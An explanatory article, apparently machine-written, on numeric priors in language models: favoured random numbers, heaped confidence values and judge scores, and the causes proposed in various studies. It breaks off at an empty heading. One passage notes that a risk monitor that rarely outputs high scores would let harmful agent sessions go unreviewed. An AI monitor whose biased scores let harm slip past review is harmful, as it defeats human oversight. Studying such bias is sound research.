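# Numeric priors in language models: how favoured numbers distort estimates, confidences, judge scores and monitoring

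## What is a numeric prior?

A numeric prior is a language model's tendency to produce some numbers more than others before the evidence in the prompt has had any effect. People increasingly ask language models, which are programs that continue text, for counts, forecasts, probabilities and grades, and the answers tend to cluster. A model grading essays from 0 to 100 may repeatedly return 85 and never 83, and a model stating its confidence may write 95 for questions of very different difficulty. A favoured number is a value that a model overuses in a given kind of task. It may be round, like 95, or not, like 42. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, found that 42 was the most common favourite when chat models picked a random number from 1 to 100.

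The clustering matters most where a number is used directly to make a decision. Stated confidence, which researchers usually call verbalized confidence, is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. Software might pass on answers with a stated confidence above 90 and send the rest to a person. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs, often those of another model (a practice commonly called LLM-as-a-judge). A monitor is a model judge that scores another system's behaviour for risk. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a typical example, in which the monitor reads the full record of an AI agent's coding session and scores it from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic harm). An operator might have a person review every session that scores above 8. If the monitor rarely writes 9 or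 10, few sessions will be reviewed, even if many were harmful.

### How a model writes a number

A language model writes text one piece, or token, at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one (*DEL* (2026), a paper on training models to predict digits, sets out the notation). The token probability of a piece of text, such as a digit, is the probability the model assigns to it as its next output, and the logprob is the logarithm of that probability. Token probability is different from stated confidence, which is how sure the model says it is in its text. For example, a model can write that it is 70% sure while assigning the characters "70" a token probability of 0.99.

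Qwen models and early Llama models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a single token for every number of one to three digits (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*). Either way, the tokens are symbols. Nothing in the token for 153 shows that 153 is next to 154, and a model can learn this only from texts in which the two numbers occur.

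When a model writes a number digit by digit, the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of each successive digit and of stopping after the last one. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, "7" a probability of 0.5 after the "1", and stopping there a probability of 0.9. The answer 17 then has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. Ansari computes the probabilities of number choices this way. The stopping term is needed because 17 begins with 1, so without it the probability of answering 1 would include the probability of answering 17, and the two couldn't be compared. Ansari also adds the probabilities of two spellings of each number, with and without a leading space, because most models treat them as different tokens.

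A decoding rule then uses these probabilities to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature sharpens the distribution when below 1 and flattens it when above 1. Some rules also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.95. Ansari reserves the term "model prior" for the distribution at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, which separates the model's own probabilities from the decoding rule's changes to them.

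These rules choose one token at a time, so they can miss the most likely number. Suppose a judge gives "8" a probability of 0.55 as the first digit and "9" a probability of 0.45, and "5" follows the 8 with probability 0.5 and the 9 with probability 0.9. The score 95 then has a probability of 0.405, and 85 has 0.275. Greedy decoding still writes 85, because it chooses the 8 before the second digit is generated.

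A model's numeric prior can also vary considerably between training stages. A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. A tuned model, the kind used in chat products, is the same model after further training to follow instructions and suit people's preferences.

### The prior and the evidence

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the data arrive. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models. A model trained to continue text has to find an output that is probable given the input, and by Bayes' rule P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). The last factor, the prior, is the probability of the output regardless of the input. It should not affect the answer in a task with only one right answer. But a model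 that is even slightly unsure gives some probability to several answers, and the prior then favours the more common one. GPT-4 correctly counted the letters in a row of 30, but it also answered 30 when the row had 29, a number that is much less frequent in ordinary text.

Withholding the evidence reveals a model's prior directly. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) did this in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, using a task in which Llama 3 decodes words written in a simple cipher. They told the model to guess the answer before showing it any coded text, and recorded the logits it gave to the candidate words. Similarly, one could ask a judge model for a score without giving it an essay.

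For numbers the idea fits in one line:

P(report y) = prior(y) × support(y) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all allowed values)

where support(y) is how strongly the evidence in the prompt backs the value y. Take a judge whose plausible scores for an essay run from 5 to 8:

| Score | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support from the evidence | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Prior weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
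| Product | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Chance of the report (product ÷ 0.20) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The evidence favours 6, but the judge is most likely to report 7. The mean score rises from 6.3 to 6.85. With greedy decoding, the judge writes 7 every time. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the probability of 7 from 0.45 to 0.64.

The prior matters less when the evidence is sharper. If the support for 6 rises to 0.97 and the other three scores share the rest equally, the judge reports 6 with probability 0.92, even with the same lopsided prior. On this account, favoured numbers mainly affect answers to vague questions and borderline cases. A prior can also improve accuracy. If most essays of this kind deserve a 7 or an 8, favouring those scores when the evidence is thin makes the judge more accurate on average. A prior does harm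 when its weights reflect something other than how often each score is right.

This model is an aid to thinking, and nobody has shown that it describes what happens inside a language model. McCoy and colleagues say they do not claim that language models compute a prior and a likelihood, only that they should behave as though they did. Even a good fit to behaviour would not settle whether they do. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) asked nine models to estimate magnitudes, such as the ratio between two lines, and fitted several formulas to the answers. One formula averages the true value and a fixed prior mean, weighting each by its precision. If the evidence is three times as precise as the prior, a true ratio of 0.8 and a prior mean of 0.5 give an estimate of 0.725. Some models' estimates did drift towards the middle of the range,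 but a straight line with no probabilities in it can describe the same drift. Ma and colleagues therefore put more trust in a different check, whether the weight on the prior grew when they blurred the images or otherwise changed the conditions. The drift is also smooth, so it would not explain answers piling up at a particular value such as 0.75.

Real outputs can also be much more lopsided than the formula suggests. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) described a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles to GPT-4o and had it complete a sentence about the colour drawn. It gave red a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure was about 50%. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) reports that under some conditions models choose almost deterministically even at temperatures above zero, and so casts doubt on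 priors that researchers infer by counting sampled answers. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) switched a small Qwen model's pick from 17 to 15 by altering a single internal activation, but they still regard how such preferences arise in training as an open question.

### People heap too

Heaping means that reports cluster on a few values. Survey researchers used the term first, and papers on language models also call it discretization, sparsity, numerical bias or scoring bias.

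The US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asks people for the percent chance of various events, from losing a job to leaving an inheritance. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, examined the responses from 2002 to 2014. Depending on the question, only 0.6% to 7.1% of responses were not multiples of 5. On the chance of living to 75, 22% of responses were exactly 50. About half the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, perhaps because the difference between 1% and 5% means more to people than the difference between 51% and 55%. People also round ratings. In *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, a study of people scoring their own health, 89% of the scores ended in 0 and 9% in 5.

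Reported mortgage balances can be checked against records, unlike reported percent chances. Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu (2017), in *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions*, compared the balances people reported in a 2013 survey with balances from credit records for the same year. The reported balances spike at round numbers and the recorded ones are much smoother, so the spikes very likely come from the reporting. People who consulted their own paperwork rounded less, and questions that required harder recall drew more rounding. Gideon and colleagues take this as a sign of satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough.

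Giustinelli and colleagues suggest treating such an answer as a range. If someone always rounds to the nearest ten, a reported 70 means roughly 65 to 75. This interpretation is riskier for a language model. A person who rounds moves from a rough belief to the nearest convenient value. A model's favoured number need not be round, and under the formula above the model can report it however far it is from the answer it would otherwise give, as long as the evidence gives that number some support.

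### Measures of concentration

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states confidences of 95, 95, 95, 95, 90, 90, 100, 100, 85 and 72 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of multiples of 5 | 9 ÷ 10 | 90% |
| Number of distinct values | 72, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 5 of 101 |
| Share of the top three values | (4 + 2 + 2) ÷ 10 | 80% |
| Entropy | 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) + 2 × 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) | 2.12 bits |
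| Total variation distance from uniform | ½ × Σ\|p(y) − 1/101\| = 1 − 5/101 | 0.95 |

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), a study of stated confidence, uses all of these except total variation distance, Ansari's main measure. Each needs a baseline. A model that used all 101 values equally often would still report a multiple of 5 about 21% of the time. Entropy is zero when every report is the same and 6.66 bits when all 101 values are equally frequent. Ansari also reports the entropy deficit, the shortfall from that maximum, which is 4.54 bits in the example. Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution uniform.

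Small samples make a model's answers look more concentrated than they are. Ten answers can cover at most ten of 101 values, so even if all ten were different, their total variation distance from uniform would be 0.90 and their entropy only 3.32 bits. Ansari avoids this problem by using token probabilities instead of counting answers, but this requires a model that exposes those probabilities.

A high figure doesn't prove a fault either. If a model solves a thousand easy sums and gives a confidence of 100 for each, its confidences have an entropy of zero and may be entirely right. The uniform distribution is a fair comparison when nothing favours any answer, as when a model is asked for a random number. In other tasks, the model's answers have to be compared with what the evidence supports, such as the credit records in the mortgage example.

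### Heaping, miscalibration and anchoring

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right. For graded scores, it means agreement with the reference level. Miscalibration is therefore an error in the level of the numbers, and it can occur with or without heaping. A model that only writes 60 or 90, and is right 60% and 90% of the time respectively, heaps but is perfectly calibrated, while one that spreads its answers over the scale but always lands ten points too high is miscalibrated without heaping. The essay judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) differed widely in severity, which is a difference in level because a harsh judge may still use every score on the scale. Subtracting ten points corrects a constant ten-point overestimate, but it can't separate two answers that were both given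 95 and should have received different numbers.

The two faults often occur together. Dai and Wang found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. The 68.4% measures the heap at 100, and the 21-point gap between confidence and accuracy measures the miscalibration. Dai and Wang interpret the gap as a sign that 100 is a default output. They may be right, but overconfidence would produce the same gap.

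Anchoring occurs when a number in the prompt pulls a model's answer towards it. If a judge gives an essay 8, but gives it 6 once the prompt mentions that an earlier grader gave it 5, the 5 has anchored the score. We can test for anchoring by changing that number and holding everything else fixed, whereas a numeric prior can appear even when the prompt contains no such number. Researchers do not always keep the two terms separate. Dai and Wang call the values that models overuse "round-number anchors", and they describe raising the bottom of the confidence scale from 0 to 60 as a probe of anchoring. But if a model keeps writing 95 wherever the scale begins, it has a favoured number and is not being anchored by the prompt.

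## Which numbers do models choose when asked for a random one?

A request for a random number supports every allowed value equally, so in the formula above the model's answers follow its prior alone. A model without favourites would return each number from 1 to 100 about 1% of the time.

Informal tests showed early on that chat models' choices are far from uniform. In April 2024, *LLMs have favorites numbers* tested three models by asking each for a random number from 0 to 100, at temperatures from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo's favourite was 47, Claude 3 Haiku's was 42 and Gemini 1.0 Pro's was 72. Multiples of 5, single digits and numbers with a repeated digit, such as 33, were rare. Six months earlier, LenioLabs had found that GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred 42, so a favourite can apparently change when a company updates a model or a tester rewords the question.

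Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, tested the behaviour on a much larger scale, making 100 calls for each combination of six models, seven languages, three ranges and six temperatures, or 75,600 calls in total. The models most often chose 3 and 4 from the range 1 to 5, 5 and 7 from 1 to 10, and 37, 47 and 73 from 1 to 100. The language of the prompt affected some models' answers. At a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 every time when asked in English for a number from 1 to 10, but 34% of the time when asked in Japanese.

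Reasoning before answering made little difference. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, considered dice, the digits of pi and the current time, and sometimes went through about 40 candidate numbers in a single call. Its answers were only slightly more varied than those of the other models, and its final answer often differed from the number it had chosen in its reasoning.

Counting sampled answers has two drawbacks. First, a hundred calls are enough to identify a model's favourites, but not to estimate the probability of each of 100 numbers precisely. (When Coronado-Blázquez increased the calls to GPT-4o-mini from 100 to 1,000 at a temperature of 0.8, the number of different answers rose only from 8 to 10.) Second, the counts depend on the decoding rule as well as the model's own probabilities.

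### Computing the probabilities directly

Ansari avoided both problems by computing the probability of every possible answer. For each number n from 1 to N, the calculation is

P(n) = the sum, over the spellings of n, of (probability of the spelling × probability of stopping after it)

share(n) = P(n) ÷ (P(1) + P(2) + … + P(N))

The two spellings, as before, are the number with and without a leading space. Suppose a model has to pick a number from 1 to 3, and its chance of stopping is the same after either spelling:

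| Number | Without space | With space | Chance of stopping | P(n) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The total of 0.80 is the probability that the model writes a bare number in the range and stops. In the other 20% of cases it writes something else, such as "Sure" or a number above the range. Dividing each number's probability by 0.80 gives the distribution over valid answers, which has a total variation distance of 0.27 from uniform.

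The total also indicates whether the model is doing the task. The base version of Mistral 7B would have been the most uniform model in the study at N = 30, with a distance of 0.061, but it gave a valid bare number only 2.7% of the time. Ansari therefore left out every case with a total below 0.10.

The method takes little compute, since N = 100 needs at most 200 short model runs. Ansari checked it against 5,000 sampled answers from one small Qwen model at N = 30. The method gave the favourite, 15, a probability of 57.9%, and the model chose it in 58.7% of the samples.

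Ansari applied the method to 18 families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), each with at most 8 billion parameters. Ansari asked each model for a random integer between 1 and N, and nothing else, with N set to 5, 10, 20, 30 and 100. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Ansari gave them two worked examples and had them complete a third. The tuned models received the request in their usual chat format. Ansari also started their replies with "Answer: " (prefilling) so that, as with the base models, a number had to come next. Fifteen families gave usable results for both the base and the tuned version.

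### Tuning makes the choice less random

In all 15 pairs, the tuned model was further from uniform than its base model. These are some of the results for N = 30, where the largest possible distance is 0.967:

| Model | Distance from uniform, base | Distance from uniform, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.178 | 0.964 | 30 | 15 |
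| Qwen3 4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The tuned Gemma 3 4B, with its answer prefilled, gave 17 a probability that rounds to 1.000, while its base model showed no preference for 17. Tuning changed SmolLM2 only slightly. The change was in the same direction in all 15 pairs, though the pairs aren't fully independent evidence because several come from the same developer and probably share training methods.

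Decoding had little effect on the models' preferences. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 changed the distributions at N = 30 by a median of only 0.035. When two favourites are nearly tied, though, decoding can determine which one appears. Ansari ran many of the models on two machines that round numbers differently, and greedy decoding gave different answers in 8 of 125 cases.

The models had the same favourite number only in the small ranges. The counts below include most tuned models twice, once with a prefilled answer and once without.

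| Range | Most common favourite, tuned | Cases | Most common favourite, base | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 | 30 of 33 | 3 | 13 of 16 |
| 1–10 | 7 | 28 of 33 | 7 | 11 of 16 |
| 1–20 | 14 | 12 of 33 | 15 | 5 of 16 |
| 1–30 | 17 | 14 of 33 | 17 | 6 of 16 |
| 1–100 | 42 | 13 of 33 | 50 | 4 of 16 |

Tuning affects models' number preferences differently. At N = 30, the probability of 17 rose with tuning in ten pairs and fell in five. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B gave 17 more than five times its uniform share, but the tuned version almost never chose 17 and gave 15 a probability of 0.993.

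Ansari concludes that the base model does not predict which number its tuned version will favour, but the tuned favourite may be present in the base model only under a prompt that Ansari did not use. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) gave two open models 15 random-choice tasks and began the answers in 100 different ways, from "Num:" to a mock drum roll. The base models' favourites depended heavily on the opening. After the first stage of tuning, the opening hardly mattered, and on most tasks the tuned model's distribution closely matched one that the base model had produced after one of the 100 openings. This doesn't yet make the favourite predictable, because Samanta and colleagues found the matching opening by comparing all 100 with the tuned model's answers, and they leave open whether anyone could identify it beforehand.

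### Endpoints and round numbers

The models agreed more on which numbers to avoid than on which to choose. The following table gives the probability of each set of numbers at N = 100, divided by the probability it would have under a uniform distribution, so 1.00 means no preference. The figures are medians across models, and the last two rows exclude 1 and 100.

| Numbers | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
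| 1 and 100 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Multiples of 10 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | 1.10 | 0.16 |

Base models chose the endpoints less than half as often as a uniform distribution would, and tuned models almost never chose them. Only tuned models avoided round numbers, hardly ever choosing a multiple of 10. Base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as other numbers, and their most common favourite was 50. The pattern was similar at N = 20 and N = 30, but those ranges contain only one or two multiples of 10 besides the endpoints, so the N = 100 result is much stronger evidence.

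Tuned models also leaned towards odd numbers, though less consistently. This is harder to measure because avoiding multiples of 10 automatically raises the share of odd numbers. After removing multiples of 5, the endpoints and each model's favourite, Ansari found that 27 of 33 tuned cases preferred odd numbers at N = 100, and the median odd number received about twice the probability of an even one. At N = 20 and N = 30, a third of the cases preferred even numbers.

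Anchoring on the N in the prompt doesn't explain these choices, because it would pull answers towards N, and tuned models almost never return N. They also don't pick a fixed fraction of N, since the most common favourite falls from 70% of the range at N = 10 to 42% at N = 100.

### How far the results extend

Ansari's models were small, and most people use much larger ones. Companies rarely disclose the full set of probabilities for their commercial models, so Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, went back to sampling, with 200 calls to each model at a temperature of 1:

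| Model | Favourite from 1 to 100 | Share of calls | Different numbers returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |

The concentration isn't limited to small models. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls, so removing one favourite exposed another. Two models break the pattern. DeepSeek's favourite was an endpoint, whereas Ansari's tuned models hardly ever chose endpoints. GPT-5.4 returned 59 different numbers in 200 calls, which made it far more varied than the others but still not uniform, since a perfect random generator would return about 87.

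The models collapse onto one answer when they produce a single draw at a time, but they can produce a nearly uniform distribution within a list. When Jang and colleagues asked them for 20 draws from 1 to 5 in one reply, the lists were almost perfectly balanced.

Ansari used essentially one wording of the request, in English. This is probably a bigger problem for the base models than for the tuned ones, because the openings strongly affected base models in the experiments by Samanta and colleagues. A different pair of worked examples could have produced different base favourites. Ansari also gave the base and tuned models different kinds of prompt, which may account for some of the gap between them. Jang and colleagues addressed this for two model families by using the same prompt throughout and adding, a quarter at a time, the changes that tuning had made. With all the changes added, the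 answers were much further from the requested distributions than the base model's were, so tuning has an effect of its own.

The calculation also misses some ways of writing a number. A model with a single token for 17 can still write it as "1" followed by "7", and Ansari did not count that possibility or measure how likely it is. The Qwen3 models ran with their usual reasoning switched off, so their results may not apply to normal use.

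### Comparison with people

People also favour certain numbers. In 1976 the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Across that survey and three earlier ones, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7. In a more recent YouGov poll, 33% of Britons chose 7 from 1 to 10, and few chose numbers near either end.

Kubovy and Psotka concluded from follow-up experiments that people asked for a number look for one that will seem spontaneous. In two of the experiments, described in the newsletter The Ruffian, only about 17% of people chose 7 when the range was 6 to 15, and the result was similar for 0 to 9 when the researcher casually mentioned 7 as an example. People also chose 27 from the twenties much more often than 77 from the seventies. These results suggest that people don't choose 7 simply because they like it. Kubovy and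 Psotka conjectured that 0 and 1 seem too obvious because they are endpoints and 5 because it is the midpoint, and that even numbers and multiples of 3 belong to familiar groups, which leaves 7.

Tuned models fit part of this account. They avoid endpoints almost completely, and at N = 100 most of them prefer odd numbers. They don't clearly avoid midpoints, since 3 was the usual favourite from 1 to 5. Tuned models also avoid round numbers, and people seem to do the same. Coronado-Blázquez cites an informal survey of 200,000 people by a YouTube channel, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices from 1 to 100. Ansari treats this as a habit of tuned models with no counterpart in the human studies he cites, because round numbers play no part in Kubovy and Psotka's explanation.

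Models' choices are much more concentrated than people's. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of calls, roughly three times the share among people. People's choices are even more spread out from 1 to 100. In *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, Nelson (2013) found 5, 67 and 69 tied for first place. But these comparisons are between many people asked once each and one model asked many times. A person with no memory of having been asked before might also say 7 nearly every time, and these surveys can't rule this out.

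### Avoiding round numbers and overusing them

Tuned models hardly ever give a multiple of 10 when asked for a random number, yet they often use round numbers in estimates. The contrast is clearest for 100, which is both an endpoint and a multiple of 10. The tuned models Ansari tested almost never chose it as a random number, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it as its confidence on most of Dai and Wang's questions. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models are different and some of those questions may have deserved a confidence of 100.

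People's preferences also change with the task. Baird and Noma (1975), in *Psychophysical study of numbers*, asked people for numbers within given limits, but not for random ones, and multiples of 10 and 100 were among the most common answers. In the US retirement survey described above, almost all the percent chances were multiples of 5. Someone who avoids 50 as a random number because it looks too neat may still use it as an estimate.

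Models plausibly learn both habits from human writing, since people write different numbers when picking at random and when estimating. The overall frequency of numbers in text could not explain the random choices. Coronado-Blázquez points out that models would then favour 1, the most common leading digit in many kinds of data, but the models in his study hardly ever chose it. Learning from human writing can't be the whole explanation either, because base models have already learned from a great deal of it, and in Ansari's experiments they began avoiding round numbers only after further training.

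A model's numeric prior, prior(y) in the formula above, therefore depends on what the prompt asks for, even before it gives any evidence about the answer. The form of the answer can matter too. GPT-4o favoured 42 when Jang and colleagues asked for an integer from 1 to 100, but its 200 random fractions between 0 and 1 averaged 0.55 and all fell between 0.27 and 0.76.

This limits what a random-number test can reveal about a model judge. A judge may favour 42 and avoid 90 when asked for a random number, but often give essays 90 and never 42. Asking the judge for a score without giving it an essay is a safer test, because the grading instructions and score range are the same as in real grading.

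## Where do the preferences come from?

An account of favoured numbers has to explain why a model prefers a particular number and why the preference is so strong. The answers may differ, because when Ansari compared 15 models before and after tuning, tuning had narrowed every model's choices but had not moved the models towards one shared number. Researchers have proposed three main explanations: models may reproduce the frequencies of numbers in their training text, they may be unable to match their output probabilities to the odds in a prompt, or tuning may train them to settle on one answer. Much of the evidence is correlational, and the best test of a proposed cause is to change it and see whether the preference changes.

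### Digits in the training text

In many kinds of data, more numbers begin with a small digit than with a large one. Benford's Law gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, counted digits in the 22.4-terabyte text collection used to train the OLMo 2 models and found that the counts closely follow this pattern. They then gave six open models seven kinds of arithmetic problem, with over 1,000 problems of each kind, chosen so that all ten digits were equally common in the correct answers. The models still wrote too many small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%, and 8 and 9 were much too rare. The skew was stronger still at the first wrong digit of incorrect answers. This fits the formula for numeric priors above,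 in which the prior counts most when the evidence is weak.

Shao and colleagues next looked for the skew inside the models. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network of small units, or neurons. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer, which gives the token probabilities the model would have if it stopped there. On problems where the model was unsure, 1 had little advantage in the middle layers and gained most of it in the last few.

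To find which part of those layers was responsible, Shao and colleagues scored how strongly each component favours a digit. The score is the sum of all ten digits' ranks in the component's ordering of the vocabulary, divided by the rank of the digit in question. If the ranks add up to 200 and the digit 1 ranks second, its score is 100. In the late layers, the model's digit scores closely tracked those of the feed-forward networks, but hardly tracked those of attention.

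The scores, summed over all neurons, also correlated at 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the training text. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison has at most ten points and any two quantities that fall steadily from 1 to 9 will correlate strongly. The training text is also OLMo's, while most of the models in these tests came from other developers.

The last experiment was an intervention. Shao and colleagues switched off (pruned) the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. These are some of the results:

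| Model and task | Share of 1s before | Share of 1s after | Wrong answers corrected, as a share of all problems | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, integer roots | 21.64% | 10.70% | 0.35% | −0.08 |
| Mistral 7B, number sequences | 11.90% | 10.71% | 0.54% | −1.42 |
| Llama 2 7B, evaluating functions | 16.26% | 11.23% | 1.36% | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, number sequences | 14.06% | 12.43% | 4.73% | +1.34 |
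| Gemma 2 9B, linear equations | 11.04% | 10.98% | 2.14% | +0.29 |

The neurons clearly contribute to the excess of 1s, because pruning them reduced it in every case. Shao and colleagues also argue that the excess causes errors, because pruning corrected so many answers that coincidence is unlikely. Results in the table cast doubt on this second claim. Pruning halved Mistral's share of 1s on integer roots without improving accuracy. On linear equations, it barely changed Gemma's share of 1s, yet it corrected 2.14% of the answers and, given the small net gain in accuracy, must have made another 1.85% wrong. Any disturbance to a model will correct some wrong answers, and the results include no figures for pruning the same number of random neurons.

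Even a clean result would not show that the training text created these neurons. Shao and colleagues say that they do not claim this, and that proving it would require controlled changes to the training.

### Whole numbers in the training text

Digit counts can't explain a favourite such as 95, because Benford's Law favours numbers that begin with 1. Counts of complete numbers explain it better. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted percentages in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and found spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%. They suggest that phrases such as "100% organic" and "95% confidence interval" may be responsible. Models also overuse 95 and 100 when they state their confidence.

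Frequency also predicts where models make mistakes. McCoy and colleagues used a billion words of web text to estimate how common each number from 1 to 100 is, then compared these frequencies with GPT-4's accuracy at counting lists of each length. Accuracy correlated more strongly with a number's frequency than with its size. The comparison with size matters because larger numbers are usually rarer and longer lists are harder to count, so list length alone could make accuracy correlate with frequency.

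*Rescaling confidence* (2026) found the preference for round numbers in token probabilities as well as in written answers. When two large open models were about to state a confidence from 0 to 100, multiples of 5 accounted for 92% and 94% of the combined probability of the five most likely tokens. This rules out the decoding rule as the main source of the heaping, but not other causes within the model. The paper attributes the pattern to how often tokens appear in training text, but does not test that link.

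The way a model divides text into tokens could also be a cause. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) compared character strings that had just made it into a model's vocabulary with strings that had just missed. Models gave significantly more probability to strings with their own token than to strings they had to build from several tokens, and the gap grew during training. A model whose vocabulary contains 100 but not 83 could therefore favour 100. This bias can't explain a preference for 95 over 94 in Qwen models, which use a separate token for each digit, or in recent Llama models, which have a single token for each of the two numbers.

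### Stated odds and output probabilities

The marble test described earlier belongs to a large study by Lovering and colleagues, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2025. They wrote three sets of problems with known odds:

- 165,000 prompts about picking a coloured object at random, for example from 17 red marbles and 99 blue ones
- 33,600 short stories with the same arithmetic, such as lightning striking one of 17 spruces and 99 cedars
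- 4,500 prompts about drawing a number uniformly from a short interval, such as 2 to 4.

They tested base and tuned versions of eight open models, and tuned versions of four OpenAI models, and compared the token probabilities of the valid options with the correct odds. Their measure is a distance between the two sets of probabilities. With two options, dividing it by √2 gives the average error in each option's probability, as long as the model gives almost no probability to anything else. Here are some results for the colour problems, with simple rules for comparison:

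| Model or rule | Distance | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 70% on the more numerous colour | 0.15 | 11 |
| Random probabilities | 0.27 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 28 |
| Always 100% on the more numerous colour | 0.47 | 33 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, tuned | 0.51 | 36 |

The 70% rule beat every model on both the colour problems and the stories. On the colour problems, most of the tuned models gave the right kind of answer, putting nearly all their probability on the two colours. Their main error was putting too much of it on one colour.

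Tuning seems to have strengthened the preference for particular numbers. In the interval problems, the likeliest number received 28% of the probability on average in the base models and 66% in the tuned ones, compared with 23% under a uniform distribution. The comparison isn't clean, because the tuned models were instructed to match the odds, while the base models continued a sentence. Lovering and colleagues also found that a base model and its tuned version had the same likeliest number in 48% of the interval problems, about twice the rate expected by chance. Base preferences therefore carry over to some extent in short intervals, although Ansari could not predict the tuned favourites from the base ones in ranges up to 100.

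The wording and order of the options also mattered. When purple came first and white second, GPT-4o-mini favoured purple for all 100 pairs of numbers. With white first, it usually favoured the more numerous colour. Llama 3.1 8B tended to pick whichever option came second. This suggests that favouring particular numbers is one case of a broader tendency to favour particular answers. Jang and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o chose heads in 85% of coin flips and G in 47% of random letters.

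Lovering and colleagues also tested whether calibration is affected by how often the numbers in the prompt appear in Dolma, a public collection of 3 trillion tokens. For each colour problem, they measured the difference in frequency between the two numbers. In the base models, larger differences were associated with worse calibration, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.71. In the four OpenAI models, they were associated with better calibration, with correlations from −0.40 to −0.61. The correlations for the other tuned models were positive in some cases and negative in others.

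Frequency may not cause either pattern. Large numbers tend to be rarer than small ones, so two numbers with very different frequencies are usually far apart, which makes the odds lopsided. Suppose the correct odds are 50:50 in one problem and 90:10 in another. A model that always splits its probability evenly is right on the first problem and 40 points off on the second, while a model that always puts everything on the more likely option is 50 points off on the first and 10 on the second. If base models are closer to the even split and the OpenAI models closer to the all-or-nothing rule, the correlations would change sign in this way even if frequency had no effect.

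### Scores before and after tuning

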